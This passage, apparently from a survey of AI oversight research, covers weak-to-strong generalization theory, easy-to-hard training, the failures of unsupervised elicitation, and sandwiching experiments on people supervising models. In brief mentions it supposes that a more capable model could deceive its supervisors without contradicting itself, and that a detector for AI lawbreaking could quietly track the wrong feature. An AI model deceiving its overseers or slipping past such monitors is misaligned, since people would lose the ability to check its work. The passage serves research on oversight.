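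Labels are still necessary when the trainer wants something that the model would not treat as the task. *Unsupervised Elicitation of Language Models* (2025) shows this with a method in which the model searches for a consistent set of its own labels instead of using outside ones. The researchers invented a person who prefers any poem that mentions the sun, and asked the model only which of two poems was better. The method did no better than guessing, because the model's standard for a good poem has nothing to do with the sun. A ward manager's idea of a fair rota may be partly like sentiment, which a language model already represents, and partly like the preference for sun poems, which somebody has to specify. The comparison to rotas is an inference, since the experiment did not involve specifications.

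### How much pretraining the student needs

If prior knowledge explains the gains, a student without it should fail, however large it is. Yao, Wang and colleagues (2026) tested this in *On the Blessing of Pre-training in Weak-to-Strong Generalization*, using 154 checkpoints of Pythia-6.9B and 317 of OLMo-7B, two open models with about seven billion parameters each. Checkpoints are copies of a model saved at intervals during pretraining. They froze each checkpoint and trained a linear layer on top of it to predict which of two chatbot answers was more helpful or more harmless, using labels from a model with one billion parameters.

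Weak-to-strong generalization was essentially absent over roughly the first 15 Pythia checkpoints, although the student had about seven times as many parameters as its supervisor. The student's accuracy then improved with further pretraining, passed the supervisor's, and levelled off with some fluctuation. Yao and colleagues call this a phase transition, but they also describe the improvement as progressive, so it is safer to think of it as a threshold the student crosses than as a sudden jump.

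A linear probe separated good answers from bad ones most accurately on the checkpoints that gained most from weak labels. For Pythia on the harmlessness task, probe accuracy explained about 90% of the variation in weak-to-strong results (R² ≈ 0.90) and predicted them better than the usual measure, pretraining loss. Some of this correlation is unsurprising because the students were also linear classifiers on the same frozen features. Probe accuracy may still be a quick way to test a possible student if some correct labels are available to train the probe.

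Yao and colleagues also analyse a simplified mathematical model in which learning the task means finding one direction in a very high-dimensional space. A random starting direction is almost at right angles to the target, and training cannot move it appreciably closer, even with correct labels. Pretraining provides a better starting direction. If it is close enough to the target, training on weak labels moves the student closer, up to a limit set by the supervisor's systematic errors. For three example functions, the proof guarantees this only when the student starts within 0.6 to 6.1 degrees of the target, but in simulations it worked from as far as about 50 degrees away.

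The theory replaces pretraining with a much simpler statistical procedure, and the experiments cover only two kinds of chatbot preference. Yao and colleagues leave mathematical reasoning and code, the subjects closest to formal solving, for later work.

### The misfit bound

Misfit is how far the trained student disagrees with the weak labels it was trained on. Charikar, Pabbaraju and Shiragur (2024), in *Quantifying the Gain in Weak-to-Strong Generalization*, proved that under certain conditions this disagreement is a minimum for the student's improvement:

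student's error ≤ supervisor's error − misfit

A model's error is the average squared difference between its predictions and the truth. Misfit is the average squared difference between the student's predictions and the supervisor's. If the supervisor's error is 0.25 and misfit is 0.10, the student's error is at most 0.25 − 0.10 = 0.15.

An invented example shows why a student's disagreement with its supervisor can be a good sign. Two jobs each take 10 hours. The supervisor estimates 13 hours for one and 9 for the other, so its mean squared error is (3² + 1²) / 2 = 5. The student can learn only a single number for both jobs, and 11 fits the supervisor's estimates best. The misfit between student and supervisor is (2² + 2²) / 2 = 4, and the student's error is 1² = 1, which equals the supervisor's error minus the misfit. Because the student could not give the jobs different estimates, it averaged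 away the supervisor's false distinction between them but kept its average overestimate of one hour.

The general proof uses the same geometry. Each way of predicting is a point, and squared distance measures disagreement. The student picks S, the reachable point closest to the supervisor's point W. The truth, T, is also reachable, and so is every point on the straight line from S to T. Moving slightly from S towards T cannot bring the student closer to W, because S is already the closest reachable point. The angle at S between the lines to W and T must therefore be at least 90 degrees. By Pythagoras' theorem, the squared distance from W to T is then at least the sum of the squared distances from W to S and from S to T, which rearranges to give the bound.

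The argument depends on four assumptions:

- The measure of error is squared difference, as in predicting a number. The theorem does not cover the percentage of right answers.
- The set of functions the student can learn is convex, which means that any weighted average of two of them is also in the set. This holds if training changes only the model's last linear layer.
- The truth is in that set.
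- Training finds the function in the set that fits the weak labels best over the whole distribution of examples, not just over a sample.

The bound requires no assumption about how the supervisor makes its mistakes. But if misfit is zero, the student makes the same predictions as the supervisor, so the bound doesn't guarantee a gain and none is possible.

High misfit is not desirable in itself, because a student that has learned nothing will also disagree with its supervisor. Such a student violates the assumptions, so the bound does not apply to it. Under the assumptions, misfit cannot exceed the supervisor's error, because the student's error would then be negative. A measured misfit of 0.30 with a supervisor's error of 0.25 would therefore show that at least one assumption had failed.

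Charikar and colleagues relax the last two assumptions, which adds error terms to the bound. If ε is the smallest error the student could have achieved with correct labels, the bound loosens by an amount proportional to √ε. For ε = 0.01, √ε is 0.1, which is as large as the whole misfit in the example above, even before multiplying by a constant. Using a finite sample of n weak labels adds terms that shrink with the fourth root of n, so halving them takes 16 times as many labels.

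In experiments with artificial data, the gain matched misfit almost exactly. Charikar and colleagues also tested the relationship on predicting molecular properties and on language tasks. They suggest using it when several weak models are available, by training a strong model on each one's labels and deploying the strong model for which the supervisor's error minus misfit is smallest. Estimating each supervisor's error requires some correct labels. They also found that when data was scarce, a less expressive model could form the better representation and should count as the strong one, which is another reason not to measure a capability gap by size.

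The theorem doesn't directly explain the OpenAI results, because Burns and colleagues fine-tuned whole networks, for which the set of learnable functions is not generally convex, and measured their accuracy. Still, their finding that larger students agree less with their supervisors' mistakes is what we would expect from the misfit account.

### Why similar examples help to correct mistakes

We can learn little about a supervisor's mistakes in practice from a convex set of functions. *Theoretical Analysis of Weak-to-Strong Generalization* (Lang, Sontag and Vijayaraghavan, 2024) uses the similarity between examples to study when a strong model corrects its supervisor's errors. (This is Hunter Lang, not the Lang whose selective method was described earlier.) In the paper's illustration, a crude supervisor sorts texts by sentiment. It labels a text positive if it contains "incredible" and negative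 if it contains "horrible", and leaves all other texts unlabeled.

The student can improve on this supervisor in two ways. The first is pseudolabel correction, where the student correctly labels examples that the supervisor got wrong. The rule would label "This film rescued a horrible week" as negative. But the text resembles texts like "This film rescued my week, and the cast was incredible", which the rule correctly labels as positive. A student that gives similar answers to similar texts will tend to label both as positive.

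Coverage expansion means that the student does well on examples the supervisor didn't label. "A dull, lifeless film" contains neither of the two words, so it isn't in the training data. "A horrible, lifeless film" is in the training data with the correct label, and the student can extend that label to the first review.

Whether a student corrects its teacher's errors depends on what kind of model the student is. A bag-of-words classifier, which adds up a weight for each word, can fit the labels perfectly by giving "incredible" a large positive weight, "horrible" a large negative one and every other word zero. It then copies all of the rule's mistakes and has no basis for classifying the unlabelled texts. A linear probe on a language model's representation of whole sentences, trained on the same labels, corrects some of the errors and does reasonably well on the unlabelled texts.

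Lang and colleagues need two conditions to turn this into a bound. The student must be robust, meaning it usually gives an example and its neighbours the same answer. Neighbours could be paraphrases, or texts with similar internal representations. The data must also satisfy expansion, meaning wrongly labelled examples have enough correctly labelled neighbours. Formally, there must be a constant c such that, for any large enough set U of wrongly labelled examples, the share of correctly labelled examples that are neighbours of U is more than c times U's share of the wrongly labelled ones.

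To see how the conditions work together, suppose the rule labels 400 of 500 positive reviews correctly and 100 wrongly, and c is 0.5. If the student copies 60 of the mistakes, it copies 60% of them, so the neighbours of those 60 reviews include more than 30% of the correctly labelled ones, or more than 120 reviews. A student that always treats neighbours alike would have to label these negative too, and so would disagree with the rule on more than 120 reviews. If it corrects the 60 mistakes instead, it disagrees with the rule on only 60. Correcting them is therefore better even if training scores the student only on agreement with the rule.

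Lang and colleagues' theory improved on earlier work. One previous bound, applied to the same example, limited the student's error on the labelled texts to 4α(1 − α), where α is the rule's own error rate. For α = 0.2, the bound allowed an error rate of 0.64, more than three times the rule's. It also treated the student as wrong on every unlabelled text, which is worse than guessing. Lang and colleagues' conditions are easier to satisfy than those in similar earlier work because the student only has to be robust on average, not for every neighbour. Researchers can in principle check expansion from a finite sample, and Lang and colleagues found evidence of it in real data, though they describe these experiments as limited in scope.

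### Overfitting to the supervisor

A student that starts by correcting its supervisor may end up copying it. Burns and colleagues tracked reward models' accuracy against the correct labels during training. Accuracy generally kept rising when the capability gap between supervisor and student was small, but when the gap was large, accuracy often rose and then fell, well before the student had seen every training example once. The student was learning patterns in the supervisor's errors that carried over to new examples, whereas in the familiar kind of overfitting, a model memorizes examples it has seen many times.

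Stopping training at the best point according to the correct labels, instead of at the end, raised PGR by about 5 percentage points for reward models and 15 for the language tasks. Stopping according to the weak labels, which requires no correct labels, gave a PGR about 10 points lower on the language tasks. With the confidence loss, which rewards the student for keeping to its own answers, the gain from stopping at the best point shrank from about 15 points to 5 when the gap between teacher and student was large.

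After plain training, students often agreed with their supervisors on a larger share of examples than the supervisors got right, which is further evidence of copying. If a supervisor is right on 70% of examples and the student agrees with it on 80%, both must give the same wrong answer on at least 10%.

Burns and colleagues tried removing doubtful labels by training only on the 5% to 20% of examples in each class about which the supervisor was most confident. This helped when the supervisor's labels were only around 60% accurate, but not once they were 70% to 80% accurate.

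### When more labels make the student worse

More weak labels may harm a student that overfits to its teacher. *An Active-Bottleneck Mechanism for Weak-to-Strong Generalization* (Zeinalpour and Najafi, 2026) works out when this happens in linear regression, where a model predicts a number from a weighted sum of its inputs. The teacher learns its weights from noisy data. The student has the same form and training rule, but learns only from the teacher's predictions on m new inputs. Training runs to the end, with nothing added to discourage overfitting.

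Suppose the teacher has 1,000 weights. With 1,000 or more labelled inputs, the student can work out every weight exactly and becomes a copy of the teacher. With 400, it can match the teacher only in part, and what it misses may be more noise than signal. With very few, it misses too much of the signal. In general, the student beats its teacher only when the number of labelled inputs, m, is in an intermediate range, which Zeinalpour and Najafi calculate from the noise and from how unevenly the inputs vary. In some cases, this range includes every m below the number of weights, and in others, it splits into two intervals.

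They then made the student the stronger model by giving it more features than the teacher. When the number of labels was the tighter limit on the student, it again improved only if m was within a bounded range. When the number of features was the tighter limit, the student improved only if it had more than a certain number of them, but extra labels then helped. In both cases, the scarcer resource filtered out the teacher's errors, and increasing the other only reduced random error.

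This is compatible with the misfit bound, even though that bound becomes tighter as labels accumulate, because the gain it guarantees depends on how much the student disagrees with its teacher (the misfit). Charikar and colleagues' student can keep disagreeing however many labels it gets, because the teacher's predictions may be outside the set of functions the student can learn. When the student has the same form as the teacher, enough labels reduce the misfit to zero, and the guaranteed gain also falls to zero.

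Zeinalpour and Najafi's theory covers only linear models and models with random features. They cite large experiments on language models by Busbridge and colleagues (2025), in which adding teacher-labelled examples eventually removed the student's advantage, even when the capability gap was wide. Generating more weak labels automatically may therefore not help, and it is easy to generate too many because labels from a small model cost so little.

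### Which errors the student inherits

The accuracy of a supervisor is an incomplete guide to its value as a teacher. Li and Cai (2026), in *Accuracy Is Not Value*, divide a supervisor's error into a part that the student can represent and a part that it cannot. For a student that learns the closest fit within a fixed linear set of functions, they show that:

student's error = A + the part of the supervisor's error that the student can represent

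Here A is the error that the student would have with correct labels. The student inherits the part of the supervisor's error that it can represent and filters out the rest. In the example with the two jobs, A was zero. The student inherited the supervisor's tendency to guess an hour too high, which added 1 to its error, and filtered out the false difference between the jobs, which would have added 4.

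Li and Cai give an example of two situations in which the supervisors' average error is 5, but the student's is 3 in one and 6 in the other. These figures could arise if A is 2 and the supervisor's error has two parts, of size 4 and 1, only one of which the student inherits. If the student filters out the larger part, its error is 2 + 1 = 3. If it inherits the larger part, its error is 2 + 4 = 6, which is worse than its supervisor's. So a less accurate supervisor can be the better teacher if its mistakes are mostly of a kind that the student cannot learn.

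Burns and colleagues saw something similar in artificial tests. In one, the weak supervisor used a subset of the student's own features, so the student could imitate its errors perfectly. In another, the errors were random noise, which the student could not predict. Students generalized better when the errors were harder to imitate, although the confidence loss could help even when imitation was easy. This pattern fits the team's worry that a model trained on human text will reproduce its human supervisors' mistakes.

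Li and Cai prove that developers cannot, in general, find out which errors a student will inherit by comparing the supervisors' predictions on unlabelled data. They construct two situations in which the inputs and both supervisors' predictions are identical, but the correct answers differ. Training on the first supervisor's labels makes the student's error 1 point higher than that supervisor's in one situation and 3 points lower in the other. When the supervisors are combined, the best weight for the first one also changes, from five-eighths to three-eighths.

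A modest number of correct labels can be enough to choose among supervisors. The number needed depends on how many independent ways the resulting students can differ, not on the size of the student's representation. There are at most one fewer of these ways than there are supervisors. These results are exact only for learners whose output is a linear function of the labels. Fine-tuning a whole language model doesn't meet that condition, so the precise formulas don't apply to the OpenAI experiments, though the distinction between inherited and filtered errors probably does.

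### Training on easy cases instead

People can avoid passing on their mistakes by labelling only the cases they are sure about. In easy-to-hard generalization, developers train a model on easy examples with correct labels and rely on it to extend what it learned to hard ones. The model has no wrong labels to copy, but it may not extend the skill far enough.

Burns and colleagues tested this with chess puzzles from Lichess, which rates each puzzle on the Elo scale. The difference between two players' Elo ratings predicts how often each wins. Lichess treats an attempt at a puzzle as a game between the person and the puzzle, so a puzzle that strong players fail to solve gets a high rating. The team fine-tuned models on correct solutions to easy puzzles, defined as those rated below a cutoff, and tested them on puzzles of all levels. They used cutoffs between 800 and 1300 Elo.

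Models trained on easy puzzles did better on average than models with no fine-tuning. After training with rating cutoffs of 900 or 1200, the improvement often extended to puzzles rated 1500 or higher. But on puzzles rated 2000 or more, the fine-tuned models did no better than before, and sometimes slightly worse. Easy training data therefore helped across a gap of several hundred Elo points, but not across a gap of about a thousand. Few other measurements of how far such improvement extends use a scale with a clear meaning. However, the ratings reflect difficulty for people, and a puzzle that people find easy can be hard for a model. The ratings also apply to a puzzle's whole solution, while the models had to find only the first move.

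The language tasks had no such ratings, so the team defined an example's difficulty by the smallest model that could reliably get it right. They then trained on sets of equal size, all correctly labelled, with different limits on difficulty. Accuracy generally rose as they admitted harder examples, so correct labels did not fully make up for a lack of hard examples. Small models got worse when the examples became too hard for them, while large models often did well after training only on easy examples.

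In a preliminary test, GPT-4 judged which of two questions was easier, and the team trained models on the easiest 30% or 50%. The results were very good, but possibly because the difficulty scores were unreliable. Some hard questions may have been scored as easy and included in the training data, which would have made the test less demanding. GPT-4 also tended to rate longer questions as harder, even though the extra context could make them easier for small models.

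### Tests on less convenient data

Most of this research uses datasets in which every question has an answer, right and wrong answers are about equally common, and the text has no other prominent feature that the model could pick up instead of the truth. *Three Concrete Challenges and Two Hopes for the Safety of Unsupervised Elicitation* (Canavan, Shrivastava and colleagues, 2026) removes these advantages one at a time. It tests easy-to-hard generalization and several unsupervised methods, which use no correct labels, on Llama 3.1 models with 8 or 70 billion parameters.

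Their easy-to-hard method was a linear probe trained on simple statements that one number is larger than another. The unsupervised methods included a probe that uses contrast-consistent search (CCS). CCS takes a model's activations for a claim followed by "true" and for the same claim followed by "false", and finds a direction along which such pairs get confident, opposite scores. Another probe used principal component analysis (PCA) to find the direction in which the pairs differ most. In a prompting method, the model labelled examples for its own prompts over several rounds. The team also combined CCS with easy-to-hard training, and pooled the scores of many probes.

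To test whether other features would distract the methods, the team gave the model pairs of solutions to school mathematics problems, one right and one wrong. In one version, the prompt also said that a professor had given one of the two answers, chosen at random. The accuracy of most methods fell by more than 10 percentage points. Unusual punctuation usually changed accuracy by under 5 points, and writing a solution in a different tense usually changed it by under 2. Canavan and colleagues suggest that the professor's opinion was more salient to the model, so the methods were more likely to find agreement with the professor instead of correctness.

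The same thing happened with features that were already in the data. When the prompt clearly asked whether politicians' statements were factually correct, every method except the pooled PCA probes gave answers that matched the statements' political leaning better than their accuracy. On comments from news sites, every method except prompting tracked toxicity at least about as well as sexual explicitness, even though the prompt clearly asked about explicitness.

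A second set of tests varied the share of safe examples in the training data. Most code that a security system reads is harmless, so training data drawn from it may contain almost no attacks. The examples were sequences of computer commands, some of which secretly downloaded and ran malware. The tests measured AUROC, the probability that a method ranks a randomly chosen safe sequence above a randomly chosen malicious one, with 0.5 for guessing. When 99% or 100% of the training sequences were safe, only the easy-to-hard probe on the 70-billion-parameter model scored above 0.75, reaching 0.87. That probe was not trained on the command data, so the mix could not affect it. On the smaller model, it scored 0.67.

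Unbalanced data was harmful in some cases but not others. On the mathematics problems, CCS and PCA did at least as well when every training solution was wrong as when half were right, which surprised the team, but they did much worse when every solution was right. Burns and colleagues at OpenAI had also got poor results from losses that reward a student for being confident when one answer was much more common than the other.

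Finally, Canavan and colleagues mixed the mathematics problems with political opinions, which have no objectively correct answer. A good method would be confident about the mathematics and give the opinions scores in the middle. They measured how much of the variation in all the scores came from differences among the mathematics scores:

relative confidence = ½ Var(mathematics) / Var(both together)

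The result is 50% if the method scores the two kinds of claim the same way, and close to 100% if it is much more confident about mathematics. Every unsupervised and easy-to-hard method had a result below 60%, including some that ranked the mathematics solutions well (AUROC above 0.8). If the two sets of scores have the same average, a result below 60% means the variance of the opinion scores is at least two-thirds that of the mathematics scores.

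*3 Challenges and 2 Hopes for the Safety of Unsupervised Elicitation* (Canavan, Shrivastava and colleagues, 2026), a shorter account of the same work, explains some of these failures. The prompting method classified all politically liberal answers as correct. Some of the other unsupervised methods learned to distinguish mathematics from politics, which was the most obvious distinction in the data but not the intended one.

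No method did reliably well on all three challenges, though pooling and combining methods sometimes helped. The study tested neither fine-tuning nor any weak-to-strong method, and its only pure easy-to-hard method was one kind of probe, so it does not directly show that the OpenAI results would collapse on similar data. It is still a good reason to doubt that they would hold without further work, because the confidence loss resembles the unsupervised methods that failed, and Burns and colleagues relied on balanced yes-or-no questions for their largest gains.

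Failures of this kind are also hard to notice, because people need these methods most where nobody has correct answers to check against. Canavan and colleagues give the example of a system for detecting AI models that break the law in ways people would miss. It could do well on every standard benchmark but track the wrong feature once in use, with no sign of this until something went badly wrong.

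## Can people supervise a model that knows more than they do?

Sandwiching gets around the lack of correct answers by testing a supervision method on questions that some people can already answer, and keeping those people out of the experiment until scoring. Ajeya Cotra proposed it in *The case for aligning narrowly superhuman models* (2021). It is called sandwiching because the model's ability lies between that of two groups of people.

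Cotra's main example was medical advice from GPT-3, a language model OpenAI released in 2020. Its training data included far more text about illness than most people ever read, but when asked about a symptom, it might continue the text as a random internet user would. In a sandwiching experiment, people with no medical training would try to get reliable advice from such a model, and doctors would then score the advice.

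She chose medicine over a game like Go because a computer can score wins and losses exactly, so a Go program can learn from them without anyone supervising its moves. Medical advice has no such signal, and neither does the translator's work. The solver does have one, because a proof checker can check its output. Sandwiching experiments are therefore relevant mainly to whether a person can supervise the translator. This is an inference, since none of the experiments paired a translator with a solver.

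### Why the experts may score but not help

*Measuring Progress on Scalable Oversight for Large Language Models* (Bowman, Hyun and colleagues, 2022) turned the proposal into a procedure with two loops. In the inner loop, the non-experts try different ways of getting good work from the model until they are convinced they have succeeded. In the outer loop, the experts compare the result with that of a model they supervised themselves, to check whether the non-experts were right.

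In the outer loop, the researchers revise the supervision method and run the inner loop again. They continue until they can say whether any method of that type is good enough and, if not, how often it fails and how much harm the failures are likely to do. The goal is a method that lets non-experts succeed on their first attempt, without expert feedback.

The experts stay out of the inner loop because people supervising a superhuman model will have no expert to ask. If the doctors supplied even a few sample answers, the advice might improve because of those answers, and the result would not carry over to a subject without experts. Bowman and colleagues also bar the non-experts from using anything experts have written. Cotra, replying to a comment on her post, agreed that no expert data should enter the training.

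She hoped that a method that worked in several subjects, and for people of several levels of ability, would keep working when a model went from slightly worse than the best experts to slightly better. That is reasonable for such a small step, but it gives little evidence that the method would work when a model is far better than the experts.

Sandwiching tests methods of scalable oversight, the supervision of systems that may outperform their supervisors. These methods are still experimental. *Comprehension Audits to Mitigate Risks from Automated AI Research* (2026) reports no documented case of a frontier AI lab using them in production.

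### The first demonstration

Bowman and colleagues ran the first sandwiching experiment, in a simplified form. They used multiple-choice questions with known answers, so no experts had to score anything. Participants could only talk to the model, a chatbot with 52 billion parameters, and could not retrain it.

One task used MMLU, a set of school, university and professional exam questions, many of which require specialized knowledge. The other used QuALITY, a set of questions about short stories of around 5,000 words. A story takes 15 to 30 minutes to read, but participants had only five, so they had to rely on the model to find the relevant passages.

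A data-labelling company recruited ten people, five for each task. They answered 100 questions with the model's help and then another 100 without it. The results come from eight of them, because Bowman and colleagues excluded one person from each group who beat the model and did much better unaided than the other four (84% against 57% on MMLU, and 89% against 49% on QuALITY). The exclusions were necessary because the experiment needs people who know less than the model, but they also made it harder to observe cases where the model was no help.

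| | MMLU | QuALITY |
|---|---|---|
| People alone | 57.2% | 48.6% |
| Model, asked directly | 57.2% | 59.2% |
| Model, best prompting method | 65.6% | 66.9% |
| People using the model | 75.4% | 76.8% |
| Weighted vote of people using the model | 78.0% | 86.0% |
| Experts (published estimates) | 90.0% | 93.5% |

In the best prompting method, the model reasoned step by step 20 times and a second model picked the most promising attempt. People using the chatbot beat this method by about ten points on both tasks. If we treat people without the chatbot as the weak supervisor and the expert estimate as the ceiling, a calculation like PGR gives 0.55 for MMLU and 0.63 for QuALITY. The 0.55 is rough because the expert figure for MMLU is only a guess by the dataset's creators.

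The participants developed some sensible habits. On MMLU, they asked the model for definitions and single facts before asking about the whole question. They also asked it whether each possible answer was true or false, restarting the conversation each time. On QuALITY, they asked for a quotation from the story and then looked it up.

But the participants also became too confident. With the model's help, their average confidence on MMLU rose from 54% to 80%, while their accuracy rose from 57% to 75%. On questions where the weighted vote reached the maximum confidence on the scale, it was still wrong 19% of the time for MMLU and 12% for QuALITY. Some participants accepted false claims because the model stated them plausibly and they knew too little to object.

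The participants also saw the correct answer after each question, which nobody supervising a superhuman model could do. Bowman and colleagues allowed this so that people would try different strategies. They don't seem to have learned much from the answers, since their accuracy improved by only 0.7% on average between the first and second halves of the work.

The knowledge gap between the model and the participants was small in this experiment. On MMLU, the accuracy gap was zero when the researchers asked the model directly and about eight points with the best prompting. On QuALITY, it was about 11 points, or 18 with the best prompting, and the time limit had created it. On MMLU in particular, the model's knowledge differed from the participants' more in content than in amount.

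### How much of the gain was supervision?

People working with a model can score higher than either would alone, even if they can't judge the model's answers. They only have to answer the questions they know and copy the model on the rest. Recchia, Mangat and colleagues (2025), in *Confirmation bias*, reanalysed the data from Bowman's experiment and found signs of this. On MMLU, people were significantly less likely to be right when their conversation with the model went beyond one exchange, and a replication showed the same pattern. People may have had longer conversations about harder questions, but we would not expect this pattern if cross-examining the model was the main source of the gain.

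By a rough estimate, copying the model could account for the whole gain on MMLU. Suppose people know some answers and guess among the four choices on the rest. To score 57.2%, they would need to know about 43% of the answers, because guessing the other 57% adds about 14 points. Now suppose they copy the model on that 57% instead, and it is right on 57.2% of those questions, as it was overall. They would then score 43 + 0.57 × 57.2, or about 75.6%, close to the measured 75.4%.

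The close match is partly luck, since real people are often half sure and the model may do worse on questions that people find hard. The same calculation for QuALITY gives about 72%, almost five points below the real score. People may have contributed something themselves there, perhaps because they could check a quotation against the story. Recchia and colleagues also say their explanation doesn't cover QuALITY.

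The strategy depends on people knowing things that the model doesn't. As models learn more, fewer such things remain, and it becomes hard to do better than copying the model on everything.

### When people have little knowledge of their own

Recchia and colleagues then ran two experiments on questions that most people could not answer. The questions covered contract law, the law of evidence, medicine (mostly surgery) and Lojban, an invented language with a grammar based on formal logic. Each question had two possible answers. The participants knew that the AI model was usually but not always right. It was right on 75% of the questions.

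In the first study, 192 people each answered four questions before and after talking to GPT-3.5, with the strategies from Bowman's experiment as guidelines. Their accuracy rose from 55%, barely better than guessing, to 71%. At the start, the model was about 20 points more accurate than they were on the same kind of questions. With a gap of that size, they would have done slightly better by accepting the model's answer every time (p = 0.007).

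Each person had one question on which the model's direct answer was wrong. In 72 of these 192 cases, they still ended up with the right answer. Recchia and colleagues read all 72 conversations:

- In 20 of them, the model supported the correct answer during the conversation, so the person didn't have to catch a mistake.
- In 40, the person got the model to contradict itself, or pieced together the right answer from what it said.
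- The other 12 included people who had clicked the wrong option, learned nothing useful or already known the answer.

People caught about a fifth of the model's errors (40 of 192) by questioning it. Most of those successes probably depended on contradictions in the model's answers, but a more capable model may be wrong without contradicting itself, or may deceive people competently. Questioning worked best here, but it could stop working with such a model, when people would need it more.

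The second study gave people better conditions. Recchia and colleagues paid 106 freelancers, all of whom had done well on a trial task, to answer 48 questions over several weeks. For each question, the freelancers read GPT-4's answer and then researched it online for about 20 minutes, without using any other AI system. People who had GPT-4's answer and no other help were right on 74% of questions, again about the same as the model.

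A separate group of ten people did the same research without seeing any AI answer and averaged 73%, with individual scores ranging from 50% to 90%. The average is rough because the group was so small, but it suggests that 20 minutes with a search engine nearly closed a gap of about 20 points. A knowledge gap therefore depends on people's time and tools as well as on what they know. The 73% average also means that people with both the model's answer and the research scored little higher than people with only one of them.

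The reason seems to be confirmation bias, the tendency to look for and favour information that supports what one already believes. After their research, people were more confident in GPT-4's answer, even when it was wrong. Their confidence rose less for wrong answers than for right ones, so the research was of some use, but it rarely changed their minds.

One of the Lojban questions shows how this can happen. The task was to choose which of two sentences better translated "At the funeral, I could do nothing but cry". The sentences differed in one word, which according to GPT-4 meant "cry" in one and "scream" in the other. GPT-4 explained both sentences phrase by phrase and chose the first. Someone who looked up the phrase for "at the funeral" and found that GPT-4 had it right might well trust the answer more. But both sentences contained that phrase, so checking it didn't help in choosing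 between them. Recchia and colleagues suspect that people often became more confident in an answer when any part of it turned out to be true.

If a ward manager found that a translator model's account of her rota had the right staffing numbers, she could easily come to trust the rest of the account too.

### What should the supervisor see?

If people rely too heavily on a model's answer, it may help to show them something besides the answer. Recchia and colleagues tried this in both studies. In the first, half the participants read the model's arguments for each of the two answers before the conversation, which resembles a single round of debate. They scored 73% and the others 69%, but the two groups did not differ significantly in how much they improved. The arguments did help on the questions where the model was wrong, but Recchia and colleagues had not planned that comparison, so it needs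 repeating.

In the second study, half the participants received a list of questions to research, which GPT-4 had written to help them check its answer. They scored 73%, against 74% for those without the list. In the first wave of 67 people, the list significantly lowered accuracy. That effect disappeared in the second wave of 39, who earned a $15 bonus for each right answer. Experts judged that only about 40% of the questions were likely to point a non-expert in a useful direction. For the Lojban sentence, for example, one suggestion was to check the phrase that both options shared.

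Google DeepMind got a better result on a different task. Jain, Bridgers and colleagues (2025), in *Human-AI Complementarity*, asked people to check the accuracy of 1,918 sentences from Gemini's answers. They also built an AI fact-checker that splits a sentence into separate claims, searches the web for each one, selects quotations as evidence, reasons about them and gives a verdict. The fact-checker was right on 87.7% of the sentences, compared with 75.1% for people working alone and 80.6% for a majority vote among them.

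Jain and colleagues first looked for sentences that people rated more accurately than the AI fact-checker did. They ran the fact-checker 50 times on each sentence and used the share of runs that agreed as a measure of its confidence. On the 280 sentences where this share was 62% or less, the fact-checker was right 60.5% of the time, and a majority vote of people was right 71.3% of the time. Using people's ratings on those sentences and the fact-checker's on the rest raised overall accuracy to 89.3%. The improvement is small because the 280 sentences were about 15% of the total. The researchers also chose the 62% threshold on the same data they used to measure the gain.

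They then showed people different parts of the fact-checker's output on the low-confidence sentences. They tested nine versions and a comparison group with no help, with about 72 people in each. Only the version that showed the search results and quotations, without the reasoning or the verdict, significantly improved accuracy.

Separating the sentences the AI got right from those it got wrong explains why. With evidence alone, people's accuracy rose from 71.3% to 79.3% where the AI was right, and did not change significantly where it was wrong (64.0%, against 61.5% without help). With the reasoning and verdict as well, accuracy reached 86% where the AI was right, but where it was wrong, people did significantly worse than with no help. Jain and colleagues call this drop over-reliance, and it cancelled out the gain.

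They also tried showing people two complete arguments for opposite verdicts, much as in Recchia's first study. People didn't over-rely on these arguments, but they didn't learn from them either, possibly because they had twice as much to read.

Combining the AI's confident ratings with a majority vote of people who had seen the evidence raised accuracy to 91.3%. Some of the gain may have come from practice, because people from the earlier rounds could take part again. In a later round, individual raters from the same pool reached 82.7% with no help. Showing them evidence made no significant difference, and showing them the AI's full output, including its verdict and confidence, made them less accurate. Help that makes beginners more accurate may do nothing for the same people a few weeks later, or may make them less accurate.

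The success with evidence came from a comparison of forms of help on the sentences where the AI was less accurate than people, although it was more accurate over the whole set. The comparison shows how to assist people who are better at the task than the AI, and a supervisor of a much stronger model will rarely have that advantage. When Jain and colleagues gave people all the sentences, the AI's help made them more accurate, but still less accurate than the AI working alone.

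Both ideas could be adapted for a translator, although nobody seems to have tested this. The ward manager could compare sample rotas, as in the remedy Dalrymple and colleagues suggest, which would give her evidence instead of a verdict. The translator could also write the specification many times, treat disagreement between the versions as low confidence, and ask her when they disagree. This would miss any mistake that all the versions shared, such as the misreading of "senior".

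### Helping people say what they want

All of these experiments had right answers that did not depend on the person answering. A translator instead has to find out what a particular person wants. One commenter on Cotra's post compared this to a business owner hiring a lawyer to write a contract. The owner doesn't know the law and has to explain to the lawyer what the deal should achieve. The commenter expected that an owner who also knew the law would get a much better contract, and thought that centuries of practice had produced no good solution to this problem.

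Zhou, Xi and colleagues (2026), in *Steering LLMs via Scalable Interactive Oversight*, tested a possible solution on people who want a website but don't know how to build one. The output was a requirements document, which describes what the site should do, who can use it and how it should look, so that programmers or an AI model can build it. Writing such a document is close to the translator's job, except that it is in ordinary language.

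The person starts with a short request, such as wanting a site for sharing recipes. The system then works as follows:

1. It breaks the task into a tree of topics. The five main branches are an overview, the core functions, general requirements such as speed and security, business rules, and the design of the user's experience. Each branch divides into smaller topics.
2. It takes one small topic at a time and asks questions that the person can answer by choosing or ranking options. The person can also say that they don't care or don't know.
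3. It summarizes what the person wants on that topic and adds this to a running list of preferences.
4. It revises the rest of the tree in the light of the list, so that later questions depend on earlier answers.
5. When no topics remain, a language model writes the document from the complete list.

The idea is that choosing between options is easier than describing a requirement from scratch, and that many easy choices add up to detailed guidance. The person never has to consider the whole document at once. They also give their input before the model has built anything, when misunderstandings are still easy to correct.

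To score the result, Zhou and colleagues needed to know what each user really wanted. They had language models write a requirements document for each of several existing websites, leaving out low-level technical details. They used this document as the target and split it into separate requirements. The score is the share of those requirements that the new document satisfies.

The main experiment used 37 test cases and only simulated users. DeepSeek-R1, a language model, played a non-expert who had the target document in mind and answered the system's questions based on it. A 235-billion-parameter version of Qwen3 did the scoring in place of the human expert. The team compared the question tree with an ordinary conversation and with coding tools that wrote the document straight from the first request.

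| Model that wrote the document | No conversation | Ordinary conversation | Question tree |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-5 | 0.481 | 0.503 | 0.670 |
| Claude Sonnet 4.5 | 0.597 | 0.565 | 0.618 |
| Gemini 2.5 Pro | 0.464 | 0.359 | 0.554 |

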